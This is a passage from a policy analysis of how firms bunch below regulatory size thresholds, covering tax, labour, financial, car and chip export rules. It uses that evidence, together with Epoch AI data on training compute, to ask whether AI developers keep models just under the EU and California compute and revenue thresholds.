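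The one possible exception was at 500,000 rupees. Wage earners below this line didn't have to file a return if their employer had reported their pay and they had no other income. This rule stayed in place after the reform, so the line remained a notch, but only because of the paperwork. Few people responded to the paperwork alone. The 2012 draft found a very small amount of bunching there and called it statistically significant, while Waseem's thesis describes the same effect as insignificant.

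The results fit the theory that a jump causes much more bunching than a slope. They are also hard to explain as an accident of the fitted curve, because the bunching disappeared where the notches had been. But the reform is weaker evidence about how people respond to slopes in the long run. Kleven and Waseem had only one year of data under the new rules, which were complicated. About 20% of the people who should have used the alternative calculated their tax under the old schedule instead. The little bunching at the new kinks was entirely below them, as if some people still believed they faced a notch. Wage earners might have responded more with more time to learn. The later version of the study doesn't analyse the reform.

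Another Pakistani tax shows that a kink can attract a lot of bunching. Most companies paid either 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover. Above that point, a company saved 35 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees it falsely added to its costs, but below it, overstating costs saved nothing, so a company that hid profit had reason to stop at the kink. Waseem and four co-authors found an excess of 4.4 times the counterfactual there. In 2008 the government suspended the turnover tax for a year, and the excess fell to 0.02. When the government later doubled the turnover rate to 1%, bunching appeared at the new kink, where profit was 2.86% of turnover.

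Waseem and co-authors attribute most of this bunching to false reporting, because the kink gave companies very little reason to change their output. A wage earner whose employer reports their pay can't adjust the figure so easily. Replacing a cliff with a ramp might therefore lead developers to stop building smaller models to stay below the threshold, but have less effect on how they report a number they can change on paper.

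## What firms do at size thresholds in labour, tax and financial law

Pakistan's notches only cost people money. Laws that base a company's duties on its size are closer to AI regulation, because a company that crosses the threshold must set up committees, write reports and let outsiders examine its work. The best-studied threshold of this kind is France's, at 50 employees.

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and report its employment contracts to the labour ministry every month. Mass dismissals also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and bases its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms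 starts to bulge at about 46 employees, peaks at 49 and drops sharply at 50. Firms were also more likely to stay at exactly 49 employees for a second year (about 12%) than at 47 (4%) or 52 (2%).

### The size of the French burden

Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so each doubling of size reduces the number of firms by the same proportion. This gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees and resumes at about 59, lower down but with the same slope. Garicano and colleagues use this drop to separate two kinds of cost. A fixed cost of crossing the threshold would make firms cluster just below 50 employees and leave a gap just above, but it would hardly affect a firm with 500. A cost that rises with every employee makes all the larger firms somewhat smaller, which lowers the whole upper part of the line.

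They estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on the pay of everyone who works in a firm above the threshold. This tax alone would raise a firm's annual costs by 1.15 average annual wages at the 50th employee. But they also find a fixed saving of 0.94 wages, perhaps because firms run better once they have to collect information about their staff. The net increase is about 6,700 euros a year, roughly a fifth of an average wage, and each further employee adds about 730 euros. The French threshold is therefore a small notch combined with a kink. The estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly additional employees become less productive as a firm grows. Other values from the economic literature give a tax of between 0.7% and 5.9%.

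The cost to the whole economy depends on how far wages can fall. The duties reduce large firms' demand for workers. If wages can fall freely, small firms hire the workers that large firms no longer want, and the loss is about 1.3% of GDP. Because France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, Garicano and colleagues assume in their main estimate that wages fall by only 70% as much as they would if they could fall freely. About 140,000 jobs then disappear, and the loss rises to about 3.4% of GDP.

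Very little of this loss comes from firms stopping at 49 employees. When wages are flexible, the output lost to firms being the wrong size is only 0.02% of GDP. The rest of the 1.3% is the cost of compliance, which is counted as pure waste. The loss would be smaller if employees valued their works councils or if safety committees prevented accidents. Garicano and colleagues found no sign that workers accept lower pay in firms with these protections. However, *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research for general readers, concedes that France's rigid wages might also explain this finding.

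### Weaker innovation below the line

A firm that wants to stay below 50 employees also has less reason to develop products that would make it grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. In their data on 182,347 mostly small firms from 1994 to 2007, the share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but dips between 45 and 49 employees.

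Other differences between firms could cause such a dip, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how firms responded to growing demand abroad. If a French firm exported cars to China, and China then imported more cars from the rest of the world, the firm had a new reason to innovate, unrelated to French labour law. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market generally led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

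They use these patterns and a model of economic growth to estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This figure is much less certain than the dip, because they extrapolate from a pattern near the threshold to the whole economy, and only 4,084 firms in the sample ever filed a patent.

The threshold discouraged only minor inventions. Aghion and colleagues found no effect on patents that later inventors cited heavily or whose text was unusually novel. A firm that expects an invention to take it to 52 employees has a reason to hold back, but one that expects to grow far past 50 has little.

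### Smaller firms, or smaller numbers on a form

All these results use the headcount that employers enter on their tax returns. French employers also send the social security system a record of each employee's job, pay and hours. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) used those records for 2002 to 2015 to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax form's definition, and found that the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

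The two headcounts often differed slightly even in firms with 30 or 40 employees, which had nothing to gain from an error. But the share of firms that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms with 50 or more employees were also unusually likely to leave out just enough to declare 49 (one for a firm with 50, two for a firm with 51), and this pattern was still visible in firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random mistakes in the payroll records would have produced similar spikes among firms that declared too many, but there were none.

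Employers could do this because hardly anyone checked. The headcount on the tax form generally doesn't affect how much tax a firm owes, so the tax office had little interest in it. Labour law instead counts full-time equivalents, and calculating those requires details of every contract. Employees and unions usually couldn't see those details, but they could look up the declared headcount in public registers. Among single-site firms, the share that had a works council or had held an election for one jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50. It didn't jump when the full-time equivalent calculated from payroll records, the legal measure, reached 50. In 2017, France's highest civil court ruled on whether a firm owed its staff a share of its 2005 profits. For one of the three months that settled the case, the works council's auditor had counted 50.00 employees and the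 employer's auditor 49.67.

Garicano and colleagues argued that large-scale cheating was unlikely, because France employed 2,190 inspectors and workers are hard to hide. They also found changes that a false headcount wouldn't explain. Just below the threshold, investment per worker was unusually high, and annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, as if firms were trying to produce more without hiring.

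In an online appendix, Aghion and colleagues reply to Askenazy and colleagues that the hours in the payroll records are unreliable, because up to 18% of the values are estimates, and that the records leave out agency workers. Such errors could smooth away a real peak. This is a fair objection to the full-time equivalents, but the peak also vanished from the recalculated headcount, which doesn't use hours and excludes agency workers by definition. Their stronger reply is that their estimates, like those of Garicano and colleagues, rely mainly on comparing small firms with much larger ones, so the results don't depend on whether a particular firm has 49 employees or 51. False reporting wouldn't easily explain the dip in patents either. Firms that hide employees are larger than they report, and larger firms patent more, so their presence just below the threshold should raise the share of innovators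 there.

Much of the French peak therefore seems to come from misreporting, and some from real adjustments in firm size. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees later hired as many people as firms declaring slightly more than 50. Ten years after understating its size, a firm was almost as likely to be over the threshold as one that had reported correctly. Many employers seem to have understated their size to delay the duties for a few years while they kept growing.

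The duties appear to be expensive. Firms that declared 50 or more employees made about 1,100 euros less profit per employee, or roughly 55,000 euros less for a firm at the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about 40,000 euros of this to works councils and profit-sharing, though staff gain the profit-sharing part. The total is about eight times the jump that Garicano and colleagues inferred from firm sizes. The two estimates cover different firms and years, but such a large gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

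### A line that only brings closer monitoring

In Spain, firms with more than 6 million euros in annual revenue face closer tax scrutiny, but the same tax rates and paperwork as firms below that threshold. They come under a Large Taxpayers Unit, which has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax office, and more experienced ones. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied 285,570 firms with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros from 1995 to 2007 and found a clear cluster just below 6 million. Averaged over all firms within reach of the threshold, reported revenue fell by about 94,000 euros, or 1.6%. The firms that bunched below it cut their reported revenue by 276,000 to 520,000 euros, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

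They used the firms' spending to work out whether firms below the threshold had really sold less or had only reported less. If productive firms had chosen to sell less, they would have needed relatively little material and labour for each euro of sales, so spending on both, as a share of revenue, should have been lower below the threshold than above it. Wages followed this pattern, but spending on materials was higher below the threshold. This fits tax evasion better. A firm that avoids the stricter auditors can claim more purchases than it made, which reduces its tax on profits and its value-added tax, and can hide part of its wage bill to reduce its payroll tax.

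The response was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing. When one company buys from another, both record the sale, so an auditor can compare the two sets of books. A restaurant's customers keep no such records, so additional auditors would find little more. Firms therefore avoided scrutiny most where auditors were likely to find something. AI developers could likewise stay below a threshold to avoid inspection, even if complying with the written duties cost almost nothing.

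Spain also never adjusted the threshold for inflation. Between 1995 and 2007, the number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 to 34,923, mostly because of inflation and economic growth, while its staff hardly increased. Crossing the threshold may therefore have brought less extra scrutiny over time, although better software partly made up for the shortage of auditors.

### Stock-market and bank thresholds in the United States

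Listed American companies face thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines three. From 1992 to 2008, companies below $25 million could publish less detailed reports. Since 2002, those below $75 million haven't needed an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. Since 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million have had lighter reporting duties.

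Companies bunched below each threshold only while its rules applied. As with the Pakistani reform, this timing makes it unlikely that something else about those amounts attracted them. The bunching at $75 million was modest, however, and had largely faded by 2010.

Companies near the thresholds reduced their float mainly by borrowing money instead of raising it from shareholders. Ewens and colleagues found no change in the companies' operations or insiders' ownership stakes. Too much debt is also costly, so the debt taken on by a company that only just finds it worthwhile to stay below a threshold gives an estimate of what the rules cost it. Extending this method to companies of other sizes puts the cost of all the rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value. A later estimate from Columbia Business School is 4.3%, and 1.2% to 1.8% for companies near certain thresholds. These costs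 explain little of the fall in the number of listed companies. Ewens and colleagues calculate that removing them all would reverse only 7.4% of the decline in new listings since 2000.

Earlier researchers, including Peter Iliev in 2010, used the same kind of threshold to study effects on outcomes such as audit fees. Ewens and colleagues warn that simply comparing companies on either side can mislead, because some companies below the threshold have moved there to avoid the rules. The same problem would affect a study that compared AI models just above and just below a compute threshold to see whether regulation makes them safer.

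The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and for some years banks with at least $50 billion also faced stricter rules meant to prevent financial crises. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, quotes estimates by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao that compliance costs a bank about 0.41% of its annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and 0.11% at the $50 billion threshold. These estimates exclude the cap on debit-card fees, which also starts at $10 billion and which Zywicki considers the most damaging of the thresholds.

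Zywicki wrote for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank with a deregulatory outlook that takes money from companies with interests on both sides of such questions. Zywicki argues that several thresholds make banks slow their growth, rearrange their assets or merge, and calls for repealing or reforming them. A merger takes a bank far past the threshold at once, so that it can spread the fixed costs over a larger business. If AI developers merged for the same reason, a threshold meant to spare small companies could leave fewer of them. But the estimated compliance costs are a small share of profits, so they are weak evidence that the thresholds alone drive banks to merge.

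### Giving firms five years

In 2019 France passed the PACTE law, which delays many duties until a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. A firm that falls below the threshold for a year must exceed it for another five years before those duties apply. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of the law justified it by citing Garicano and colleagues' high cost estimates.

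The delay lowers the cost of crossing the threshold but does not remove the jump in cost. If a firm discounts future costs at 10% a year, duties that start five years later cost it about 38% less in today's money. In the earlier model of an AI developer, the range of developers that stop short of the threshold depends on the square root of the cost, so the same saving would shrink that range by only about a fifth. The delay also gives firms a new reason to shrink, or to claim they have, in the fifth year.

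Earlier, shorter delays had mixed results. A French firm used to need a works council only after it had spent 12 months of the past three years over the threshold, and Askenazy and colleagues found no cluster of firms that had stopped growing at 11 employees. American companies could keep filing simplified reports until their revenue or float had exceeded $25 million for two years in a row, yet they still bunched below $25 million. The French studies use data from 2015 or earlier, so they can't show whether a five-year delay makes more difference. Delays also make employees in growing firms wait longer for the protections.

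### From French firms to AI developers

Researchers could see the French peak because the country has about 200,000 manufacturers. Only tens of AI models are near the EU's upper threshold, too few to fit a reliable curve. The small number makes enforcement easier, though, because a regulator could ask every developer near a threshold for its training records, whereas French officials didn't check the headcounts of hundreds of thousands of firms.

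Those records would be easier to verify for developers that rent computing power than for those that own their data centres, which leave fewer records with other companies. A cloud company has invoices for the computing power it rents out, much as the Spanish manufacturers' customers had their own records of what they bought. The French evidence suggests that, if nobody checks, some developers would leave part of their training out of the count before they did less of it.

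The French burden also grows with every employee, whereas most AI duties apply once per model or company and don't increase much with compute. A developer far above the threshold therefore has little reason to make its models smaller. Garicano and colleagues' estimate of the loss to the French economy depends on all large firms shrinking a little, so it is almost no use for estimating the losses from AI thresholds.

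Growth is the other big difference. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years and still make a living, but a frontier developer can't keep its models the same size for that long and stay in business. Growth also matters at revenue thresholds. If companies near California's $500 million line reacted as strongly as the Spanish firms that bunched, they would hold back at most about $44 million of revenue. A company whose revenue doubles every year has about a one in eight chance of landing within $44 million of the line when it first crosses, and even if it held back that revenue, it would pass the line a year later.

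A five-year delay like France's would work badly for AI models. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate, frontier models would use about 3,000 times as much of it after five years, and the model that first crossed the threshold would probably be out of use before its developer's duties began. A delay of a year or two would do less harm for a revenue threshold, because it would give a young company time to hire compliance staff while the duties attached to its models continued to apply.

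## Products designed to fit under technical limits: cars and AI chips

A company only partly controls its revenue, but its engineers decide how heavy a car is or how fast a chip runs. If a law sets a threshold on such a property, they can treat it as one more design requirement, often with plenty of time to meet it. Japan's 2009 fuel-economy standards, for example, had a target year of 2015. A single design decision also determines which side of the threshold every unit sold falls on. Training compute is similar because developers also choose it in advance.

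### Fuel-economy ratings in the United States

The US Gas Guzzler Tax adds $1,000 to the cost of a new car rated just under 22.5 miles per gallon, and more at each of several lower thresholds. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that car makers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to end up just on the better side of such thresholds. A maker can do this without cheating, by using different tyres or gearing to raise a rating slightly.

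Sallee and Slemrod found the same behaviour around the fuel-economy labels that buyers see. The labels round to whole numbers, so a car rated at 23.5 miles per gallon shows 24 and one rated at 23.4 shows 23. No tax depends on the rounding, so car makers must have thought the higher number alone was worth some engineering work. If customers thought less of designated developers, AI developers might likewise avoid designation even where the duties were light.

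### Japanese cars that gained weight

Heavier cars need more fuel, so Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the older of two recent schedules, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 once a car reached 1,520 kg. Adding 10 kg to a 1,510 kg car therefore lowered its target by 19%. Each company had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They found that versions clustered at the weights where the easier targets began. There were 3.75 times as many versions at 1,520 kg as they estimated there would have been without the thresholds, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. They estimate that the rules led car makers to make about 10% of versions heavier, by an average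 of 110 kg.

The timing supports this explanation. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, with steps at different weights, the bunching moved to the new steps. The excess cars were also confined to the 10 kg band that started at each step, so the frictions that kept many Pakistani taxpayers from responding to notches hardly seem to have affected car makers.

The estimated increase of 110 kg is less certain than the piles of cars at the steps. The distribution of weights has no obvious gaps below the steps, so the additional cars probably came from a wide range of weights. Ito and Sallee assume that no car moved up by more than one step, so their estimate is too low if some did. Under the new schedule, most steps were about 110 kg wide instead of 250, and the estimated increases for ordinary cars were smaller, at 50 to 92 kg. But the same assumption rules out large increases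 when the steps are narrow, so these figures don't show how much the finer schedule reduced the distortion.

The added weight worked against the purpose of the standards, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the additional weight in each year's new cars leads to about 100 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes, at a cost of about $1 billion. This assumes that the heavier versions, which are 10% of all versions, also make up 10% of sales, so the estimate would be wrong if they sold unusually well or badly.

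Weight-based targets avoid a problem with a single target for all cars, which would be easy for small cars to meet and very expensive for large ones. Ito and Sallee simulated both systems and found that weight-based targets were more efficient overall if companies couldn't trade credits with each other, although the added weight cancelled part of the gain. A single target with trading would work better, because a company that found the target expensive could pay another to exceed it, and no company would have a reason to make its cars heavier.

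From 2009 the government also paid about $1,000 to anyone who bought a car that met its new target early, or $700 for the smallest class. A maker could qualify by improving the engine or by adding enough weight to reach the next step, which had an easier target. When a rule's strictness depends on a second attribute, companies have a reason to change that attribute, whether or not doing so helps with the original problem. The EU's exemptions for open-source models below 10^25 FLOP might have a similar effect, because they give developers a small reason, unrelated to a model's risks, to choose an open licence.

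### The first limits on AI chips

The US government has put thresholds on AI hardware since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to China. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, would normally refuse these licences, so companies mostly couldn't sell chips above the threshold there.

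A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two limits at once. The first was 4,800 for arithmetic performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives it as 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results.

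Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 on the first measure and had links of 600 gigabytes per second, so it was over both limits. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could respond within weeks because it only had to restrict part of an existing chip. It later did the same with its next generation, selling the H800, which scored over three times the limit on the first measure but was legal because its links were slower.

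The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that the chips spent less time idle while data moved between them.

### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test, explaining in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It kept the performance limit of 4,800 but defined the measure more clearly and called it total processing performance. It also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres.

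Without the second measure, density, a buyer could have replaced each banned chip with several smaller ones. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes density as a way to prevent this. For example, a small chip with a score of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence even though its total score is well below 4,800.

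The bureau also created a middle category of chips, for which exporters had to notify it in advance. The government then had 25 days to review the sale and could object. The rules for data-centre chips going to China were as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
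| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Anything else | Anything else | Neither under this rule |

A chip with a score of 2,400 could avoid the notice only if its density was below 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is nearly twice the area of Nvidia's chips at the time. So for a large chip of ordinary size, the highest practical score that avoided the notice was just under 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, with a density of about 2.9.

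Nvidia cut the H20's total processing performance, which the rule measured, to about 15% of that of the H100, the full-strength chip it sold elsewhere. But it kept the H100's fast links, which the rule no longer measured, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's, which the rule had never measured. Customers valued both features, and fast memory is especially useful for running a model after training.

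Nvidia also adapted a gaming card. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed advance notice only if they scored 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,280, and Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored about 4,710.

### The position in late 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use. Three months later the government said it would allow H20 sales again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

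Since then, Nvidia's access to China has depended more on negotiation than on redesign. President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a chip far above the 2023 limits, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the US government began considering licences for it case by case. The government collected a 25% tariff on the sales by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

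Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

In the same week in November, the government extended its controls from selling chips to renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim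 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

### Changing what the rule measures

The US government could have responded to the A800 by lowering its limit on link speed. Instead it replaced link speed with density, then added memory speed and link speed for chips like the H20, and finally began regulating who uses the chips. Lowering a limit catches existing products, but companies can still compensate by improving anything the rule doesn't measure. A regulator that finds AI developers training just below a compute threshold could likewise lower the threshold or change what the rule covers. If a developer had used better training data to maintain its model's capabilities with less compute, a lower threshold might catch that model, but the developer could use the same method to keep its next model under the new threshold.

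Changing the measure quickly can cause problems for companies, which asked the bureau for longer notice so they could study new rules and set up compliance programmes. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Short notice prevents this but can make products worthless after a company has paid to develop them, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows. AI developers would face a similar risk if a regulator lowered a threshold after they had trained a model, so some might stay well below the threshold.

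Precise rules are also easier to design around. Some companies had complained that they could calculate the 2022 performance measure in several ways, so the bureau replaced it with a clear formula. Exporters could then work out exactly when they needed a licence, including how fast Nvidia could make the H20 without one. A vaguer rule would have been harder to exploit, but one commenter warned the bureau that firms unsure of a complicated rule might "over-comply" by giving up legitimate sales.

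### Why a model developer might behave differently

The chips are strong evidence that an AI hardware company will lawfully design products to fit just under a published threshold when access to a large market depends on it. The H20 was 1.3% below the relevant threshold, and the RTX 4090 D was about 2% below. Nvidia didn't have to hide anything, because the government had published the formula and anyone could check the result.

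A developer whose model exceeds the EU's upper compute threshold faces a much smaller penalty, because it can still sell the model if it carries out the additional duties. In the earlier worked example, where L was $200 million, a developer would cut its model to 15% of its best size only to avoid a jump in costs of more than about $720 million. That is hundreds of times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance costs.

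Nvidia also gave up less than the H20's specifications suggest, because it kept selling the full-strength chip in other countries. A developer that trained a smaller model to avoid EU duties would have a weaker product everywhere, unless it trained a second model for Europe or kept the larger one off the European market. Either might make sense for a company facing a ban, but would be expensive if the company only wanted to avoid writing reports.

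The RTX 4090 D is a closer comparison, since Nvidia only had to notify the government before selling the full-strength card. But the government could object to the sale, so by selling the weaker card Nvidia avoided the risk of losing customers as well as the paperwork. AI developers who notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the threshold don't need its permission to sell the model.

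The car studies are more relevant to moderate burdens. No Japanese car maker lost its market by selling a car of 1,510 kg, and no American one paid a tax because its label showed 23 instead of 24. They adjusted their cars because small changes were cheap and they could make them precisely. A developer whose planned model is only 2% over a compute threshold may be in a similar position. A developer planning a model at three times the threshold would have to give up far more to get under it, and neither the car studies nor the chip cases are evidence that it would do so just to avoid paperwork.

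## Training-compute and revenue thresholds: is there bunching among AI developers?

If AI developers treated compute thresholds the way Japanese car makers treated weight classes, many models would sit just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and few just over. Critics of compute thresholds expect something like this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that developers might game a compute threshold instead of dealing with risks. Cohere develops language models for businesses, so it knows the incentives firsthand but also has a commercial interest in lighter rules. Brookings reports a similar worry that companies will arrange their business to stay under California's $500 million revenue line. Both sources describe a possibility rather than observed behavior.

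According to Brookings, much of SB 53 turns into law what the big companies already said they were doing, which is another reason to expect little avoidance in California. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it largely matched the company's existing practices. For such a company, the cost of crossing the threshold (F in the earlier worked example) is close to zero, so it would have little reason to shrink a model to stay below.

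### The case for counting compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives six reasons to base thresholds on training compute. Compute roughly tracks how well a model performs, every developer needs it, and it is an objective number. Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

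However, advance estimates of training compute also make bunching easier. Verification makes it harder to lie about compute but doesn't stop a developer from training a smaller model.

The article recommends using compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating the threshold. Developers would have less reason to stay below such a threshold than below the EU's upper one, because crossing it would only mean that a regulator looked more closely at the model.

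Cohere mainly objects that a model's capabilities can grow in ways that a count of training operations misses. The article accepts this and cites research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling their training compute would. At that rate, a developer that stopped at the threshold instead of using 22% more compute would make up the difference in under three months. Its competitors would improve too, so this would matter most to a developer that wants a model good enough for its customers rather than the best one.

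### What the EU counts

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to the same article. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU counts all the compute the developer uses to improve the model's capabilities before release, including for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by other AI models). A model that took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^23 for the rest would therefore be over the upper threshold, although most outside estimates would put it under.

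The developer also has to estimate training compute early enough to notify the Commission in time. Fine-tuning is the hard part to plan, because developers often decide how much to do after seeing how the model turned out. The margin that careful developers leave for it would probably spread out any bunching of models below the threshold.

The EU's allowance for modifying someone else's model is a third of the original training compute, which can exceed the EU's upper threshold. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B. Another company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without becoming a provider, but training its own model from scratch with the same compute would put it over the upper threshold. Meta would still have duties for the original model, but the rule gives other companies a reason to build on large existing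 models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have used a fixed amount instead, treating a covered model as new if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The models on either side

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could estimate the training compute of 25 of them. Its table of *Compute-intensive models* also covers smaller models, up to early 2025. The counts below combine both sources, excluding three fine-tuned versions of other models in the table. The upper limit of each range is about 58% above the lower limit, so five ranges span a tenfold increase.

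| Training compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.63 to 1.00 | 9 |
| 1.00 to 1.58 | 7 |
| 1.58 to 2.51 | 6 |
| 2.51 to 3.98 | 6 |
| 3.98 to 6.31 | 3 |
| 6.31 to 10.0 | 1 |
| 10.0 to 15.8 | 1 |
| Above 15.8 | 1 |

The number of models falls gradually as training compute increases, with no obvious cluster just below 10^25 FLOP and no gap above it. Close to the threshold, more models are above it than below, the opposite of what the bunching theory predicts. Six are between 10^25 and 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP, and only two, xAI's Grok-1.5 and Reka Core, are between 8.2 × 10^24 and 10^25.

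The other seven models in the lowest range used between 6.8 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This could be bunching at a cautious distance below the threshold, but it may partly reflect popular model and dataset sizes, much like the round incomes that Pakistani taxpayers reported. Four of the seven, three from Meta and one from Alibaba, have 70 to 73 billion parameters and were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. Six of the nine models in the lowest range came from companies (Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google) that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so those companies were not avoiding the threshold altogether.

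Hardly any models are near 10^26. The closest are OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The largest on the list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. It came out seven months before California passed SB 53, so Brookings is probably wrong that no model had reached the state's threshold.

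### Why the missing pile proves little

Epoch AI compiled its list before the EU's duties applied, and about a year before the Commission gained the powers, described by The Next Web, to inspect models and restrict access to them. Both of the models just below 10^25, and five of the six just above it, appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so their developers had little or no reason to avoid the threshold. The list is more useful as a rough baseline distribution, which researchers could compare with that of models trained from 2026 onwards.

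The sample is also very small, with only 23 models in the table between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If they were spread evenly on a log scale, about two would fall in the 22% band where developers stop short in the worked example. Even if all of those developers had stopped at the threshold, only about two models would have moved, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Distinguishing bunching from chance would require about 46 models in that tenfold range, with their training compute known exactly.

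The exact training compute of most models isn't known. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades its estimates by reliability: "confident" ones should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. When developers reveal too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. If a developer deliberately kept a model just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24, the model could therefore easily appear in the data at 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25. In one of the checks, the method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25, when it had really used 7.9 × 10^24.

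Errors this large would blur together a pile of models below the threshold and a gap above it, and adding more models would hardly help. The estimates for models closest to 10^25 FLOP are among the least certain. Epoch AI's figure for Grok-1.5 is just the midpoint, on a log scale, of a range from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch AI instead assumed 10^25, just above the threshold, because the model performed better than the company's previous one, which had used about that much.

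Data on newer models may be even more limited. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, despite the rapid growth in training compute. Models trained with more compute probably exist, but their developers haven't published enough for outsiders to estimate how much they used. A regulator with access to training records could test for bunching much better than anyone can with public figures.

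### Leaders pass the threshold quickly

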